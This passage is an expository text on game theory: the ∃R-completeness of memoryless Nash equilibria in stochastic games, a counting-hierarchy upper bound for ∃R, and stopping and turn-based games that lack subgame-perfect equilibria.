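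### Players who enforce the mixture themselves

The requirement that players 2 and 3 each expect ½ came from outside the game, but we can build it in by letting each of them end the game before player 1 chooses. Player 2 first either continues or ends the game with payoffs (0, ½, 0). If player 2 continues, player 3 either continues or ends it with payoffs (0, 0, ½).

If player 1 favours player 2 with probability above ½, player 3 expects less than ½ and would leave. Player 2 would then get nothing by continuing, so he leaves first. If player 1 favours player 3 with probability above ½, player 2 expects less than ½ and leaves at once. Player 1 gets 0 in both cases. She can get more than 0 in equilibrium only by tossing a fair coin, because then nobody gains by leaving.

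The game still has pure equilibria. In one, player 1 plans to favour player 3, and player 2 leaves immediately. But no pure equilibrium gives player 1 anything, however much memory the players have.

### Probabilities as real variables

Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, used exits of this kind to turn systems of polynomial equations into games. They asked whether a given game with terminal payoffs has a memoryless equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified amount.

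The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that φ", where φ combines polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be translated in polynomial time into deciding whether such a statement is true. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes it as an analogue of NP in which the solution to be checked may consist of real numbers. These numbers may have no finite decimal expansion, as with the solutions of x² = 2. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in ∃ℝ and is as hard as any other problem in the class.

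A memoryless profile is described by finitely many real probabilities. Polynomial equations and inequalities can express that each player's strategy is optimal in the Markov decision process obtained by fixing the other players' strategies, and that her payoff is high enough. The equilibrium question therefore belongs to ∃ℝ.

To prove hardness, Hansen and Sølvsten start with quadratic equations in non-negative variables x₁, …, xₙ that add up to 1. Each variable xᵢ has a vertex vᵢ, where player 1 favours player 2 with probability xᵢ and player 3 otherwise. At another vertex, player 1 favours player 2 with probability x′ and player 3 otherwise. Just before this vertex, players 2 and 3 can each leave for vᵢ. Player 2 stays only if x′ is at least xᵢ, and player 3 stays only if 1 − x′ is at least 1 − xᵢ. If neither leaves, x′ must equal xᵢ, so the new vertex copies the variable.

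To multiply two variables, the game has player 1 make two such choices in a row, with players 4 and 5 enforcing the second. Play continues past both choices with probability xᵢxⱼ. Players 6 and 7 then split a reward of 1 in proportions that depend on the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in the equation. A chance vertex adds up the terms by selecting i and j at random.

As an example, take the equation ½x₁² − x₂² = 0. With n = 2, players 6 and 7 expect

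¼ · (¾x₁² + x₁x₂) and ¼ · (¼x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂).

When x₁ + x₂ = 1, these payoffs add to ¼, and they are equal exactly when the equation holds. Each of the two players has an exit worth 1/8, so both stay only if x₁ = 2 − √2 and x₂ = √2 − 1 (about 0.586 and 0.414). In the full game, half the plays start at v₁ or v₂ and the other half evaluate the polynomial. The payoff demand is ½ for each of players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 reaches ½ only if nobody uses an exit, and the demands of players 2 and 3 force x₁ + x₂ = 1. Every memoryless equilibrium that meets the demands therefore uses irrational probabilities, even though every number in the game's description is rational.

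The construction depends on memoryless play, which forces Player 1 to use the same probability at vᵢ whether the token started there or arrived through a player's exit. With memory, she could use different probabilities in the two cases, and the copies would no longer have to match.

The arena has no cycles, so backward induction easily finds a pure equilibrium. Only the payoff demands make the problem hard. The problem is probably easier if the arena is a tree. For two players on a tree with chance vertices, the corresponding problem is NP-complete.

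### Without chance, and without payoff demands

Hansen and Sølvsten also removed the chance vertices, adapting a construction by Ummels and Wojtczak. In the simplest case, three new players simulate a chance vertex that has two successors with probabilities p and 1 − p. One player chooses the successor, and the other two can exit for payoffs of p and 1 − p. The chooser has to mix in exactly these proportions to keep both of the others from exiting. With p = ½, this is the earlier game in which player 1 gets nothing unless she tosses a fair coin. Two groups of three players are enough to replace every chance vertex in the construction.

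| Question about memoryless equilibria | Arena | Players needed for ∃ℝ-completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Does one meet given payoff demands? | Acyclic, with chance | 7 |
| Does one meet given payoff demands? | Acyclic, deterministic | 13 |
| Does a particular player win with probability 1 in one, if all terminal payoffs are 0 or 1? | Acyclic, with chance | 8 |
| Does any exist? | With cycles and chance | 7 |
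| Does any exist? | With cycles, deterministic | 13 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Before the main game begins, each player with a payoff demand can exit. In the version with chance, exiting leads with probability ½ to a terminal that gives the players with demands twice what they demand, and otherwise to a game with no memoryless equilibrium, such as the three-player ring with a random start. These players receive nothing in that game, so their expected payoff from exiting is exactly what they demand.

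If a player leaves with positive probability, the token may reach the game with no memoryless equilibrium, so the whole memoryless profile cannot be an equilibrium. A memoryless equilibrium therefore exists only if no player wants to leave, which means the main game has a memoryless equilibrium that meets the demands. Without chance, the exits lead directly to the three-player game with seven vertices, and Hansen and Sølvsten lower the players' rewards in the main game so that leaving is worth 0.

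They obtain the same result for games in which all players have reachability objectives or all have safety objectives. Those games are hard only with chance vertices, because Alluwaym and colleagues proved that games without chance vertices always have a memoryless equilibrium.

### A lower ceiling for ∃ℝ

The best general upper bound for ∃ℝ had been PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, since Canny proved it in 1988. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE.

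The first level of the hierarchy is the class PP, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability above ½, however slightly. At each further level, the algorithm may also call a solver for problems in the level below.

Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, settled the question by placing ∃ℝ in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof, which was completed on 29 September. On 6 October OpenAI released a similar proof, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists under existential–universal real sentences, with a bound at level 26. The problem was difficult because a solution may need enormous coordinates that satisfy only equations of very high degree. Computations in the counting hierarchy can determine single digits of numbers too long to write down, and Meiburg's proof reduces the search for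 a real solution to such computations.

All the equilibrium problems in the table are therefore in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy too. They remain ∃ℝ-complete, and therefore NP-hard, so the new bound does not make them tractable. Meiburg also proves a stronger upper bound for comparing sums of square roots, the problem behind several earlier hardness results. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for PP can solve it.

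### Payoff bounds with unrestricted strategies

If the players may use any strategies, no algorithm can decide whether a game has an equilibrium that meets given payoff bounds. Hansen and Sølvsten recount that Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for ten players with terminal payoffs and chance vertices, and for fourteen players without chance. Das and colleagues later reduced the number of players to five for games with chance. In deterministic concurrent games with reachability objectives, the problem is undecidable with just three players, even if the only requirement is that one particular player wins.

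These results concern players who maximise expected payoffs. Brice also studies extreme pessimists, who value a lottery at its worst possible outcome, and extreme optimists, who value it at its best. If every player is one or the other, deciding whether an equilibrium meets given bounds is NP-complete, and if all are optimists it takes polynomial time. In the opening example, player 1's fair coin would be worth 0 to players 2 and 3 if they were pessimists and 1 if they were optimists. Any coin that could land on either side would have the same value to them, so the exact probabilities would not matter.

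### A stopping game with no exact solution

Credible threats can require mixing even when nobody prescribes the payoffs. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass the token.

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

The players rank the outcomes as the two mechanics do, so by the earlier argument the game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. It has no subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the players can randomise and remember the full history of play.

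Suppose there were one. Player 2 can stop at any of his turns, so he expects at least 1 at each of them. He also expects at least 1 at player 1's turns, because she either stops, which gives him 2, or passes the token to him. He expects exactly 1 at her turn only if she is certain to pass and he expects exactly 1 at his own next turn.

Now suppose that at some turn player 2 stops with positive probability. Passing must then be worth no more than 1 to him, so player 1 is certain to pass next. When the token returns to him, he expects exactly 1, so passing is again worth no more than 1 and she is certain to pass again. Repeating the argument shows that she never stops from then on. To expect 1, player 2 must therefore eventually stop with probability 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of −2, less than the −1 she could get by stopping.

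So player 2 never stops, whatever the history. Player 1's best reply is never to stop either, so player 2 gets 0 when he could get 1. This contradiction also rules out a memoryless everywhere equilibrium, because such an equilibrium would be subgame-perfect.

This game has no pure subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. All the payoffs are whole numbers, so a player who can gain by deviating from a pure profile can gain at least 1. Any such ε-equilibrium would therefore be exact, and no exact pure equilibrium exists. No deterministic schedule can replace the mixture here, although a four-step clock did in the discounted quitting game.

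As with the mechanics, a small amount of mixing does much better. Let player 1 always stop, and let player 2 stop with probability η at every visit. If player 1 passes n times and then stops, she expects

−2 + (1 − η)ⁿ,

which is about −1.10 for η = 0.01 and n = 10. If she always passes, she gets −2. So stopping at once is a best reply, and player 2 could gain only η by never stopping. Because both strategies are memoryless, the same calculation holds after every history, and the profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least η.

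### Payoffs that jump up at infinity

The exact equilibrium fails because of the same jump in payoff as in the mechanics' game. If player 1 waits forever, player 1 gets −2 if player 2 stops with any positive probability at each visit, but 0 if player 2 never stops.

Let e be player 1's payoff when nobody ever stops. If e is −1 or less, there is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium in positional strategies: player 1 always stops, since she has no reason to wait, and player 2 always passes. If e is above −1, the proof that no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists applies unchanged.

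A general condition of this type is lower semicontinuity. A payoff is lower semicontinuous if, whenever a sequence of plays agrees with an infinite play for longer and longer, the infinite play's payoff is no higher than the lower limit of the payoffs along the sequence. In the stopping game, plays in which player 2 stops later and later form such a sequence for endless play. They pay player 1 −2, while endless play pays her 0, so her payoff violates the condition. Player 2's payoff satisfies it.

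*Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan, 2009) proves that two-player games with lower-semicontinuous payoffs have a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* extends this to any number of players when the payoffs are bounded, and shows that the players do not need to randomise. Lower semicontinuity is not necessary, however. When e = −1.5, player 1's payoff still jumps up in the limit, but the positional equilibrium exists.

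Both papers contrast their theorems with an example from Vieille and Solan's 2003 paper, *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games*. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan describe it as a game in which a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium need not exist. The later paper restricts this claim to pure strategies. The restriction matters because Vieille and Solan proved that a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium always exists in their class of stopping games, where the order of turns is fixed in advance, if the players may mix with probabilities that depend on the stage of the game. They found that mixing is needed only in degenerate cases, such as the stopping game above.

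### When mixing fails too

Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues showed in 2014 that some turn-based games have no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for small ε, even if players can randomise. Their example has two players, two vertices and bounded payoffs that do not depend on how a play begins, according to *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022).

The payoffs of the stopping game give a game of this form. Player i owns vertex i, and at each step the owner of the current vertex either keeps the token there or moves it to the other vertex, but no player can end the game.

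| What the token eventually does | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at vertex 1 forever | −1 | 2 |
| Stays at vertex 2 forever | −2 | 1 |
| Keeps moving between the two vertices | 0 | 0 |

Both players always staying is a Nash equilibrium from vertex 1. If player 1 moves the token to vertex 2, player 2 keeps it there, and player 1 gets −2 instead of −1. But player 2's threat to keep it there is not credible, because once the token is at vertex 2, he would rather return it to player 1, who would keep it, so that he gets 2.

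In the stopping game, player 2 could make his threat credible enough by stopping with a small probability, because stopping was a single irreversible move. Here he has to carry out his threat by staying at every step forever. If he leaves with the same positive probability at each step, he eventually leaves with probability 1 and the threat is empty. If he never leaves, he gives up the chance of getting 2. He can use memory to leave with smaller and smaller probabilities, so that he stays forever with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But the longer he has stayed, the more likely he is to stay forever, and eventually he would gain almost 1 by leaving.

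The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law, which implies that if an event has positive probability after some history, then its probability is as close to 1 as we like after some longer history. Suppose there were a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with ε below ½.

1. Player 2 can guarantee 1 by always staying at vertex 2, so he expects at least 1 − ε after every history. If the token could keep moving between the vertices forever with positive probability, then after some history this would be almost certain, and he would expect almost 0. So the token almost surely settles at one of the vertices.
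2. At vertex 1, player 1 can guarantee −1 by staying. She therefore expects at least −1 − ε, so the token settles at vertex 2 with probability at most ε. Player 2 expects at least 2 − ε.
3. At vertex 2, player 2 can move to vertex 1 at once and expect at least 2 − ε. He therefore expects at least 2 − 2ε already, so the token settles at vertex 2 with probability at most 2ε, which is below 1. This holds after every history, so by the zero-one law the probability is 0.
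4. Only player 2 moves at vertex 2, so his strategy must make him leave it with probability 1 after every arrival. If player 1 now always leaves vertex 1 at once, the token keeps moving forever and she gets 0. In the supposed equilibrium she gets −1, so she gains 1, which is more than ε.

Each player's payoff here depends only on which vertices are visited infinitely often, as with a Muller objective, but takes three values instead of two. Turn-based win-or-lose games with Muller objectives always have exact, pure subgame-perfect equilibria.

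Weaker forms of equilibrium still exist. The 2022 paper on shift-invariant payoffs proves that every finite two-player game with bounded payoffs of this type has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even if the players move simultaneously. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) proves that every game with bounded Borel payoffs and any number of players has, for every ε > 0, at least one history after which an ε-equilibrium exists.
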